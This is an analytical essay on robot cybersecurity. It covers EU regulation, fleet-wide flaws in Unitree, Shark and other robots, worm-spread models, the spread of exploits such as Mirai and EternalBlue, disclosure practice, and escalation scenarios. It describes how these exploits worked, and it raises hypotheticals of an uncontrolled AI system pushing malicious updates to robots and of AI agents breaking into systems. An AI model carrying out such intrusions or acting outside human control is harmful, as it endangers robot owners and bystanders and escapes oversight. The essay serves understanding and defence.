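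The wording on evidence doesn't require the machine to keep the evidence where altered software can't reach it, and an intruder with root access could erase an ordinary log. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to explain how makers can meet the rules on corruption, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says it is still a final draft.

Extra rules apply to autonomous mobile machines, such as warehouse vehicles. If a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and position, along with alerts about danger. The machine must not run unless this supervisory function is active. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must still carry out its safety functions by itself while following these orders. Under a more general rule, designers must avoid monitoring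 that requires long concentration, which fits the research on vigilance.

These rules assume that the machine reports its state correctly. The information must be accurate, but it comes "from the machinery", and the rules on supervision don't require an independent source. They also allow remote orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this includes the order to stop. An intruder who cut off the camera view might disable the remote stop just when the supervisor needed it, unless the machine stopped by itself, as the rule on inactive supervision seems to require.

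The regulation doesn't cover weapons, machines designed for military or police use, most road vehicles or many household appliances. Driverless taxis and military robot dogs therefore fall outside it, and robot vacuums probably do too.

Manufacturers have tried to delay the cybersecurity rules. CECIMO, the association of European machine-tool makers, asked in its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) for a postponement to December 2027 to avoid two rounds of compliance work. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the industry put the cost at more than €1 million per platform design. The European Trade Union Confederation had already opposed a delay, arguing that the risks of remote access were not new and that companies that had failed to prepare would not do so with more time.

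The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept the January start date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, through further rules due by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment also gives the January date, and RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn 2026 notice from a Swedish research institute, still lists cybersecurity among the requirements that start then.

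The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products with software, and part of it already applies. Ravia and Hammer's *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (2026) explains that manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification.

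This duty begins only when the manufacturer learns of the problem. If altered software hides an attack from both the owner and the manufacturer, the attack won't be reported. The duty also doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has found but no attacker has used, so Hypershell could still decline vulnerability reports about its exoskeleton without breaking this rule.

The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. The act itself requires them to provide security updates for a support period, which must normally last at least five years. Factory robots often stay in use much longer, and their owners may put off installing updates to avoid stopping production.

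## How one flaw reaches many robots

Signed updates, security chips and stop buttons protect individual robots. But robots of the same model run the same software, so an attacker who gets past the protections on one can often get past them on the rest. The size of the attack depends on how many robots share the flaw, how the attacker reaches them and how quickly someone fixes it.

### Mistakes that machines share

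In his 2016 paper on autonomous weapons, Scharre argued that differences between people protect against mass failure. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so while one soldier may shoot at a friendly vehicle, thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type. Even if autonomous weapons failed less often than weapons that people control, many of them failing together could be catastrophic.

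Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, and each has a 0.1% chance of a dangerous failure in a year. The army should expect an average of one failure a year, whether or not the failures are related. If they are unrelated, the chance of no failures in a year is about 37%, and the chance of more than ten is about one in 100 million. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that no robots fail that year and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. A shared flaw produces more years without failures, so a good safety record is poor evidence that the army's robots don't share a flaw.

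Machines have failed together in this way by accident. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the aircraft lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre uses the case to show how hard it is to test complex software, but it also fits his argument about shared flaws. The aircraft all had the same software, so they failed together even though each had a different pilot.

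He slightly overstates the contrast between people and machines. Soldiers share training, orders and equipment, which can give them the same bad habits. The Army investigation into the Patriot shootings criticised the units in general, rather than one careless operator, for trusting their system. Identical machines fail together only if they meet the same conditions, as the F-22s did because they were flying the same route. Robots spread across a country might meet a rare condition months apart, which would give their owner time to repair most of them after the first failure.

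An attacker can remove that delay by choosing a trigger that every robot meets at the same time, such as a date, so Scharre's argument is stronger for hacking than for accidents.

### How much one weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its explosive power, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. He compares four weapons that could use the same sensor to find and attack enemy radars. Two are real weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives into a radar when it finds one. The other two are drones that were hypothetical when he wrote.

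| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time in the air | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone with human approval | The drone proposes and a person approves | Long enough to search a wide area | Several, each approved separately |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Several, with no approval |

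Suppose a fault makes the sensor mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit a friendly radar only if one lies within its narrow view during its short flight. A Harpy also carries one warhead, but it has much more time to find a friendly radar and a much larger area to search. Its operators can stop launching more Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. The supervisor of the drone that needs approval can refuse further shots after the first mistake, while the fully autonomous drone could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

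The potential damage grows with the number of weapons in use. Fifty Harpys with this fault could destroy at most 50 wrong targets, while 50 autonomous drones with four missiles each could destroy 200. Scharre therefore wants armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time.

His comparison assumes a malfunction. Human approval is a less reliable safeguard against an attacker, who might reprogram the supervised drone to skip the approval step or send the supervisor a false picture of the target. The safeguard would still work if separate hardware blocked the launch until a valid approval arrived and the supervisor had another way to check the target.

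### Three routes to a large attack

An attacker with an exploit for one robot can repeat it on others without discovering anything new, but attacking them one at a time takes effort for each machine, and the attacker may have to travel. For example, CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, describes flaws in seven models and product lines of Ecovacs vacuums that could let an attacker send them malicious updates. One flaw was a predictable password for the Wi-Fi connection between the vacuums and their base stations. An attacker using that flaw would have to get within Wi-Fi range of each home, which would limit one person to a small area, such as a street.

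The maker's cloud or update service is a much faster route, because the robots are already connected to it. An attacker who can misuse the service doesn't need to find the robots or go near them.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. An attacker infects one machine, which then attacks others within its reach, so the worm can spread without a central service or an attacker visiting each robot. Nobody has reported a worm spreading among robots in use, but security researchers have described two sets of flaws in Unitree's robots that could have allowed one to spread.

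### UniPwn and the key that every robot shared

On 20 September 2025, researchers published UniPwn, an exploit for Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Andreas Makris, who later took control of the Yarbo mowers, found the flaws with Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew.

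Four quite different Unitree robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth so that a new owner can connect them to the internet. They all protected this exchange with the same built-in encryption key, barely checked who was sending the settings, and failed to separate the settings from commands. An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore run programs with root access. The four robots shared these flaws because, according to GCVE (2025), a public register of vulnerabilities, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same original code.

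The researchers said a worm could use these flaws to spread, with an infected robot finding other Unitree robots nearby and attacking them automatically. Their reasoning is sound, because each robot already had the key needed to get into the next one. But their published proof of concept only restarted a robot, so the spread was a prediction they had not demonstrated. Makris also warned that an attacker could add a program that runs whenever the robot starts, sends out data and blocks new firmware. This would reprogram the robot and prevent the usual repair.

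*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes a hypothetical attacker who takes control of a robot during a hostage rescue or bomb disposal and walks it towards other robots to infect them. Unlike most computers, a robot that can walk can bring new targets within range. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time. Makris said he had tried to warn them before publication but received no answer.

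The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and that month it stopped replying. After the researchers published the exploit, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not removed the vulnerability.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and put the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network until a repair arrived. He told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". His company sells robot security, but owners can fairly complain if they have to break into a product to protect it.

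A similar weakness may have lasted much longer in some robots. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) reports that the video maker Benn Jordan could still run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field. Posch doesn't give the firmware version, so the robot may have lacked the latest updates.

### UniBLEed and a cloud service that gave away keys

Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed attack on the G1 EDU humanoid, which he published in August 2026, also began over Bluetooth and ended with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classifies the weaknesses as missing authentication and a memory error, in which a program writes data outside the space set aside for it. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

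By then, each G1 EDU had its own key instead of one shared by every robot. A nearby device could obtain only an encrypted copy, which Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. This would have been a large improvement, but the service decrypted the key for anyone with a Unitree account, even a free one, without checking whether they owned the robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

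Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but he tested only two robots in the same room. The test is better evidence of robot-to-robot spread than existed for UniPwn, because he passed the attack between machines. It can't show how fast a worm would spread through a warehouse or how often an attempt would fail.

Because the attack depended on the cloud, it was also easier to stop. In July 2026, before Laflamme published his work, Unitree began releasing a robot's key only to accounts linked to that robot. The Hacker News reports that this broke the exact method he had used to spread the attack. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. With UniPwn, the shared key was inside every robot, so Unitree could not make a similar central fix.

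Fixing the weaknesses in the robot itself required new firmware. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released the fix, version 1.5.5.0, on 1 September. An attacker who collected keys before July might still be able to use them on robots with older firmware. Laflamme praised Unitree's response, and the company paid him at least $5,000 for his reports. A year earlier, the company had stopped answering Makris, so its handling of such reports seems to have improved a good deal.

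Laflamme said an intruder with root access could, among other things, replace the robot's onboard AI models and turn off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so without collision detection it could hurt someone by walking into them.

### One vacuum's certificate and a million others

An attack using the fault in Shark's cloud service didn't need to spread from robot to robot. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, which proved to Amazon's servers that it was genuine. But Shark's rules allowed a vacuum with a valid certificate to send commands to other vacuums as well as receive its own. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a professional security tester who called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The servers verified each machine's identity but didn't limit what it could do.

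The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, had to open one vacuum to extract its certificate, but after that he could work remotely. He tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought. He used a certificate from one to control another and, on a model with a camera, to watch its live video.

He also watched one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 gave a reply suggesting that they supported the command feature. He didn't try to control those machines, so some might not have obeyed, and he wrote that the exact number affected was difficult to estimate. A certificate from one region worked only in that region, so the attack was limited by Amazon's division of its cloud into regions, which it had made for other reasons.

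James writes that the researcher reported the fault to Shark's maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026 and that the company acknowledged it on 12 March. In July it promised a completion date by the 10th but missed that deadline. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the researcher made the fault public on 13 July. SharkNinja repaired it on 20 July, 20 weeks after the researcher's report. There is no public evidence that criminals used the fault.

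Two other companies had faults in their cloud services in 2026. The fault in DJI's service exposed its Romo vacuums, and Tatar (2026) reports in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that DJI fixed it with automatic patches. In October, Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the DJI fault, showed that he could get into the service behind Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that after he altered the stored memory and responses of a Verge reporter's toy, it called her by the wrong name, insisted that the Earth was flat and later gave sexually explicit orders.

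The Eiliko case is closer to reprogramming than the others, because Azdoufal changed stored information that shaped the toy's later behaviour. He did this to one toy, with the reporter's cooperation. He said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once, which is plausible given his access, though he rightly didn't test it. The toy still refused some harmful requests, such as to advise a child to get into a stranger's car, so he hadn't removed all its safeguards.

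### How fast a worm could spread

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why a worm can seem slow at first and then spread suddenly:

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of robots, *I* is the number infected and *t* is time. The rate *b* is how many others an infected robot would infect per hour if all of them were still uninfected. The part in brackets is the share of robots still uninfected. At the start this share is close to one, so the number of infected robots grows by roughly the same percentage each hour. The share then falls towards zero as the worm runs out of robots to infect.

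If the worm starts in one robot, the solution is:

*I*(*t*) = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−*bt*))

Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots and *b* is one per hour. The worm infects half of them after ln(99) ≈ 4.6 hours and 90% after ln(891) ≈ 6.8 hours. With 1,000 robots, it would infect half after about 6.9 hours, so having ten times as many robots would gain the owner little time.

The rate of one per hour is an example, because nobody has measured *b* for a robot worm. The model also treats the number of infected robots as a smooth quantity and ignores chance, which matters most when only one or two robots carry the worm. The worm could die out if somebody happens to switch off the first robot before it infects another.

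An emergency patch works best early. If the owner patches every uninfected robot after three hours, the worm will have infected about 17 robots, compared with about 60 after five hours. The owner must still clean the infected robots, which may be difficult if the worm blocks updates, as Makris warned.

Patching some robots beforehand protects them and slows the worm's spread to others, because some of its attempts go to machines it can't infect. Robots of another make also slow the worm if they don't share the flaw.

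| 100 robots, *b* = 1 per hour | Robots the worm can infect | Time to infect half of those |
|---|---|---|
| All unpatched and within reach of one another | 100 | 4.6 hours |
| 50 patched beforehand | 50 | 7.8 hours |
| 50 of another make, without the flaw | 50 | 7.8 hours |
| In a line, each reaching only its neighbours | 100 | About 49 hours |

The last row assumes that the worm starts at one end and takes an hour to pass from each robot to the next. Its limited range slows the worm considerably, because only the infected robot next to an uninfected one can pass it on. If the 100 robots worked in ten buildings out of range of one another, ten in each, the worm would infect at most ten until a robot moved between buildings. Robot vacuums seldom leave home, so a Bluetooth worm might rarely spread beyond an apartment block. Delivery robots that pass each other in the street would give it many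 more chances to spread.

Cleaning infected robots quickly can stop a worm altogether. Let *v* be the share of robots that are already immune and *r* the rate at which the owner cleans and patches each infected one. The worm can keep growing only if:

*b*(1 − *v*) > *r*

With *b* at one per hour and no immune robots, the owner would have to repair each infected robot within an hour, on average. If half were immune, the owner would have two hours. In either case, the owner would need to know which robots carry the worm. If the worm has no visible effect until a set date the following week, the owner may not clean any robots before all 100 are infected. The model's times give a rough idea of how long the worm would need to stay hidden.

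An attack through the cloud doesn't follow this curve. If a service let an attacker send 1,000 commands a second, the attacker could reach all 673,816 machines in about 11 minutes, except any that were switched off. A worm starting in one machine with *b* at one per hour would need more than 13 hours to infect half of them, even if every machine could reach every other. But a cloud attack passes through a service that the maker controls, so the maker can look for one vacuum sending commands to thousands of others, limit how many it may send, or shut the service down. The maker has no such central point for stopping a worm that spreads over Bluetooth.

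### Whether a mixed group of robots is safer

The warehouse calculation suggests that an owner should buy robots from several makers, so that a flaw in one make would leave the others working. But variety has drawbacks, and it doesn't reduce every kind of risk.

Suppose each make of robot has a 1% chance a year of an attack that takes over every unit, and attacks on different makes are unrelated. An owner with 100 identical robots has a 1% chance a year of losing all of them. If the owner buys 50 of each of two makes, the chance of losing all 100 falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 50 rises to about 2%. The average loss is one robot a year in both cases.

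That is a good exchange for a hospital that can manage with half its delivery robots but not without any, unless a single compromised robot can do most of the harm. An intruder needs only one vulnerable robot to get into the hospital's computer network, and having two makes of robot gives the intruder two chances to find one. An army faces both problems, since one weapon firing on the wrong target could be a disaster, and a whole fleet doing so would be far worse.

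Robots of different brands or shapes may also have more in common than they seem to. A buyer who mixed Unitree's robot dogs with its humanoids would still have had UniPwn's flaws in both. Robots from unrelated companies could also share a flaw if they use the same operating system, Bluetooth software or learned model. To check for this, the owner would need to know what software each robot contains, and makers don't always publish that.

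Each type of robot needs its own spare parts, training and connections to the owner's other systems. Someone also has to test and install its patches, so a company with ten types may leave some unpatched for longer. Variety makes tampering harder to investigate, as Dragon Sector found with the Polish trains. Monitoring software that looks for one robot behaving differently from the others works best on a group of identical robots.

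Shared software spreads repairs as well as flaws. SharkNinja protected its vacuums with one change on its own servers. Sharing can also spread the cost of careful security work over every machine that uses the result. Few companies would pay for a proof like the seL4 microkernel's for each of several kernels. But a repair can spread only if the maker produces one, and about half of the known weaknesses in robots have no confirmed fix.

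Most owners are probably better off running the same software on every robot but giving each one its own secrets and permissions. If each robot has its own key, a stolen key doesn't give access to the others, and the owner doesn't need a second set of spare parts. Yarbo, for example, gave each mower its own certificate. But the Shark vacuums also had separate certificates and the G1 EDU robots had separate keys, and their makers' cloud services undid that protection. The server must also check which robots each user or machine may control.

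A maker can also release updates in stages, starting with a small share of its robots and waiting to see whether they misbehave. This limits the damage from a faulty or malicious update, but leaves the other robots exposed to any flaw that the update repairs. A day's delay may be reasonable when nobody is exploiting the flaw. But if a worm is exploiting it and can infect half the robots in a warehouse in under five hours, the maker would do better to send the patch to every robot at once.

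## How exploits pass between attackers and whether conflicts escalate

In discussions of hacked robots, "escalation" can mean three things. An attack may reach more machines, as when a worm spreads between robots in a warehouse. More attackers may start using the same exploit. Or the victim may retaliate with more force than the attacker used, which could widen the conflict. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, because thousands of criminals can share an exploit, for example, without starting a war.

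No robot exploit is publicly known to have passed from one group of criminals to another. The record is longer for exploits of ordinary computers and household devices.

### Mirai's code and the attacks that followed

In 2016, malware called Mirai infected home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. Researchers matched those passwords to 84 devices or manufacturers, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. In September they attacked OVH, a large French hosting company, and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs.

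On 30 September, one of Mirai's creators, Paras Jha, posted its code on a hackers' forum. He later admitted he did this to have an innocent explanation if the police found the code on his computers. Three weeks later, a network of devices running a Mirai variant attacked Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. In late November, another variant, which added an exploit for routers, cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

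Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, measured a peak of 600,000 infected devices at the end of November, two months after Jha posted the code. The number fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The variants competed for the same vulnerable devices, so infections did not rise in proportion to the number of attackers.

When Jha posted the code, he gave a working tool to people who might not have been able to write one. Several variants already existed by then, so publication was not the only cause of the later attacks. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes several hacking groups that reused the code. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) shows that malware for such devices rose from about 13,000 items in 2016 to about 81,000 in 2018, though only some of it came from Mirai.

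### EternalBlue and the patch that came first

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows, built an exploit called EternalBlue and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which someone had stolen from the NSA.

On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began to spread using EternalBlue, encrypting files and demanding ransoms. It infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, malware called NotPetya used the same exploit, mainly against Ukraine. Both governments blamed Russia's military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

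The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry appeared and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Installing it would have kept WannaCry's worm out, but it only partly protected against NotPetya, which also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones. NotPetya entered many companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, so some victims were infected because they installed updates, as security experts recommend.

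An exploit loses its value only as owners install the patch, and some take a very long time. EternalBlue did its greatest damage after it had been announced, discovered and used, which makes it a clear exception to Vignard's claim that exploits for unknown flaws are "worthless once announced, discovered or used". In August 2018, nearly 17 months after Microsoft's patch, a WannaCry variant stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

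Other exploits have spread among attackers even faster. When Microsoft disclosed four flaws in its Exchange email servers in March 2021, at least ten groups were soon using them, and some had started before the patch came out. But publishing an exploit doesn't always lead to a major outbreak. After Microsoft patched a Windows flaw called BlueKeep in May 2019, security researchers feared a new worm. A working exploit became public that September, and criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency, but no worm on WannaCry's scale followed. The exploit often crashed the computers it attacked, which made it a poor basis for a worm.

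### What would be different with robots

Mirai could run on many kinds of hardware, and its operators did not need to know whether they had taken over a camera or a router, because either could send traffic. An attacker who wanted only a robot's internet connection would not need to know the model either. Making the robot hurt someone is harder, because the attacker has to know how that model moves and which commands it accepts, and code that makes a robot dog jump does not work on a robot lawnmower.

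This variety offers less protection when one maker uses the same software in many models, as Unitree did. Makers also supply ready-made movements, so an attacker may be able to make a robot jump without knowing how its legs work.

Distance would limit some of the new attackers. Anyone can download UniPwn, but it works only within Bluetooth range of a Unitree robot. Sharing it could produce many small attacks in different cities. Attackers can exploit flaws in a maker's cloud service from anywhere, but only until the maker repairs its servers. The exploits most likely to last as EternalBlue did are therefore those that work over the internet against software on the robot itself.

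Owners may be slower to fix security flaws in robots than in office computers. Joven describes devices like those Mirai infected as "rarely monitored and almost never patched", and many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Attacks on robots can also have worse consequences, because they can cause injuries, which can't be undone the way a company can restore encrypted files from a backup.

Criminals usually want money, so a shared robot exploit would probably lead to extortion and spying long before it led to organised violence. Ransomware in a factory or stolen video from a home could make them money, but making a stranger's robot attack its owner probably wouldn't. The robot exploit UniPwn has been public since September 2025, and there seem to be no known cases of criminals using it.

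AI may speed up the sharing of exploits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing built on one another's work to break into computer systems.

### Publishing a flaw or keeping it secret

A researcher who publishes a flaw warns owners but also alerts attackers who could exploit it. Mirai and EternalBlue show the harm that releasing working code can do. But criminals or thieves released that code, so both cases are weak arguments against researchers who warn the maker first.

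Publication also pushes makers to respond, though not always with a complete fix. SharkNinja delayed for months, then repaired its cloud service a week after the researcher went public. Unitree announced fixes only after researchers published UniPwn, and those fixes were incomplete.

Keeping a flaw secret works only while nobody else finds it or steals the exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that software makers didn't know about. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. If that rate stayed the same for ten years, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw would be:

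1 − (1 − 0.057)^10 ≈ 44%

If a robot had five such flaws and discoveries were independent, outsiders would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one within ten years. The real figure could be higher, because the study could count only discoveries that became public, and AI systems have since made flaws easier to find. But a low annual rate means that a government can often keep an exploit to itself for years, which is why governments stockpile them. The estimate also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

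The usual compromise for disclosing flaws in consumer robots is sensible. The researcher tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and then publishes enough for owners to protect themselves. The researcher can keep the working exploit private for longer, or publish a version that does something harmless, as happened with UniPwn, although skilled attackers could adapt that version.

Military robots are different because an army can patch its own weapons without telling the public. Publishing a flaw would help the army's enemies more than its soldiers, who can't choose another supplier. The security researcher Olejnik notes that militaries rarely disclose such flaws. He cites a 2018 report in which the US Government Accountability Office said testers routinely found serious ones in American weapons. But complete secrecy makes it hard for legislators, or allies who bought the same weapon,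 to know whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

Export controls are unlikely to stop exploits from spreading, because anyone can copy software and send it abroad in seconds. Vignard reports that an earlier attempt at such controls, under the international Wassenaar Arrangement, hindered legitimate security research.

### Weapons turned on their own side

Researchers have described several ways hacked robots might start wars, but all are hypothetical, and neither the Mirai nor the WannaCry attacks started one.

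In the simplest case, an enemy makes an autonomous weapon attack the army that owns it. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer examines this possibility in *Subverting Skynet* (2022). He starts from the premise that the rules and routines governing such a weapon inevitably contain flaws. An adversary can exploit these flaws by tampering with the algorithm during design, corrupting the data used to train it, or spoofing, which means altering physical objects that the weapon has learned to respond to. The weapon might then stop working or attack its owners.

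Experiments on robot arms have shown that tampering with training data can work. The Patriot shootings in Iraq showed that a weapon can kill its own side before anyone stops it. But those shootings were accidents, and nobody has publicly documented an enemy causing a similar shooting by reprogramming an autonomous weapon.

Vignard adds that an army might ground every weapon of the same type while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. Grounding them would be a serious military loss, but the conflict would escalate only if the army also blamed an enemy and decided to strike back. It might do so sooner if it feared its remaining weapons would fail next.

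Maschmeyer concludes that no technical fix is available yet and proposes two strategic ones. Armies can use counterintelligence to catch people who tamper with their weapons, and can keep enough human-controlled forces to defeat any weapons that turn on them. Both are expensive, and the reserve force would cancel much of the savings expected from autonomous weapons. He finds that the risks of autonomous weapons currently outweigh the benefits. This conclusion is reasonable for weapons that choose human targets with learned models, since nobody can yet prove that such models are safe. It is less convincing for simpler weapons, because DARPA's helicopter tests showed that verified software can enforce at least some limits.

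### A battle that nobody ordered

Vignard warns of a "flash conflict", in which automated systems on two sides provoke each other faster than people can intervene. The scenario depends on four premises:

1. Both sides use systems that can respond to an attack without waiting for a person.
2. Each system treats the other's response as a new attack.
3. Each response is at least as strong as the one before.
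4. The exchange does serious damage before people understand it and stop it.

Escalation between two autonomous systems could begin by accident, or an attacker could start it deliberately, for example by making one system wrongly register that the other had fired. The attacker might belong to neither side.

Vignard's comparison is with two online booksellers whose pricing programs pushed a biology textbook from under $40 to more than $23 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its own at about 1.2706 times that. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%:

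0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

Starting from $40, the price would pass $23 million after 56 rounds. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so that would take eight weeks. At one round a second, it would take less than a minute. Each program did what its owner had told it to do, so neither had an error in the ordinary sense.

Such loops are more familiar in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push US share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading one important contract was enough to halt its fall, and most prices soon recovered. But both sides in a market use the same exchange, which can pause trading and cancel trades. Opposing armies have no equivalent that could pause their systems or undo a missile strike.

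The second and third premises are the weakest. An air defence system that shoots down an incoming missile doesn't normally fire back at the country that launched it. A loop would form only if at least one side let a system retaliate by itself and the other side's system responded in kind. Edward Snowden alleged that an NSA programme called MonsterMind might automatically strike back at the source of a cyberattack. Even if he was right, the programme would have struck at computers. No flash conflict between autonomous weapons is publicly known. Armies can make one much less likely by requiring human approval for any attack beyond immediate self-defence, as long as an attacker can't bypass the approval step.

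### Malfunction, order or hack

Suppose a military robot crosses a border and kills people, and its government says that someone hacked it. The deaths look the same to the attacked country whether the robot malfunctioned, followed an order or obeyed an intruder, and the best evidence may be inside the robot, which its owner controls. The owner may not know the cause either. If the attacked country's leaders fear another attack, they may assume the worst and retaliate before anyone learns the cause.

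RAND tested a related situation in discussion exercises in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible.

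The participants wanted different responses depending on the attacker. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting by itself, they would need China's help quickly to stop it from spreading. They could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

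That supports the claim that a victim's response would depend on knowing who was responsible, and that delay would be dangerous. It isn't evidence of how likely retaliation would be. The exercises had no comparison group that faced the same deaths from a conventional attack. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Participants also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

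Real governments have sometimes held back from retaliating. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów while Russia was bombarding Ukraine. Early reports blamed Russia, but Poland and NATO waited, and the next day they said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said jamming had sent some of them off course, while Poland called the incursion deliberate. Poland shot down several of the drones and consulted its allies but did not attack Russia.

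Both cases show that an ambiguous attack doesn't force a government to retaliate. But neither involved a known hack, and both concerned a country with strong reasons to avoid war with a nuclear power. A government would have a better reason to wait if the other side could quickly share trustworthy evidence, such as signed records from a security chip.

### RAND's robot insurgency

The largest scenario comes from Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. It concerns robots equipped with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their argument runs as follows:

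1. Millions of mobile robots with skilful hands and powerful onboard computers will work in American homes, streets and businesses.
2. Many of them will share a vulnerability.
3. A hostile state, or an AI system that people no longer control, could use it to send malicious instructions, perhaps as a software update.
4. The robots could carry out these instructions intelligently, so the attacker wouldn't have to steer each one.
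5. Together they could do damage on the scale of a war.

One hypothetical example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones deliver explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads so that emergency services can't get through, and autonomous locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle about a third of US container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

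This is a warning about a possible future, and some of its premises are stronger than others. The Shark and Unitree cases support the claim that one flaw can expose many robots. But each involved only one maker, while the port attack needs trucks, drones and locomotives from different makers to act together. The attacker would need several exploits that all worked on the same day. Someone would also have to obtain explosives and load them onto the drones. Hacked cars driving into crowds or blocking ambulances would require fewer steps and could still kill many people.

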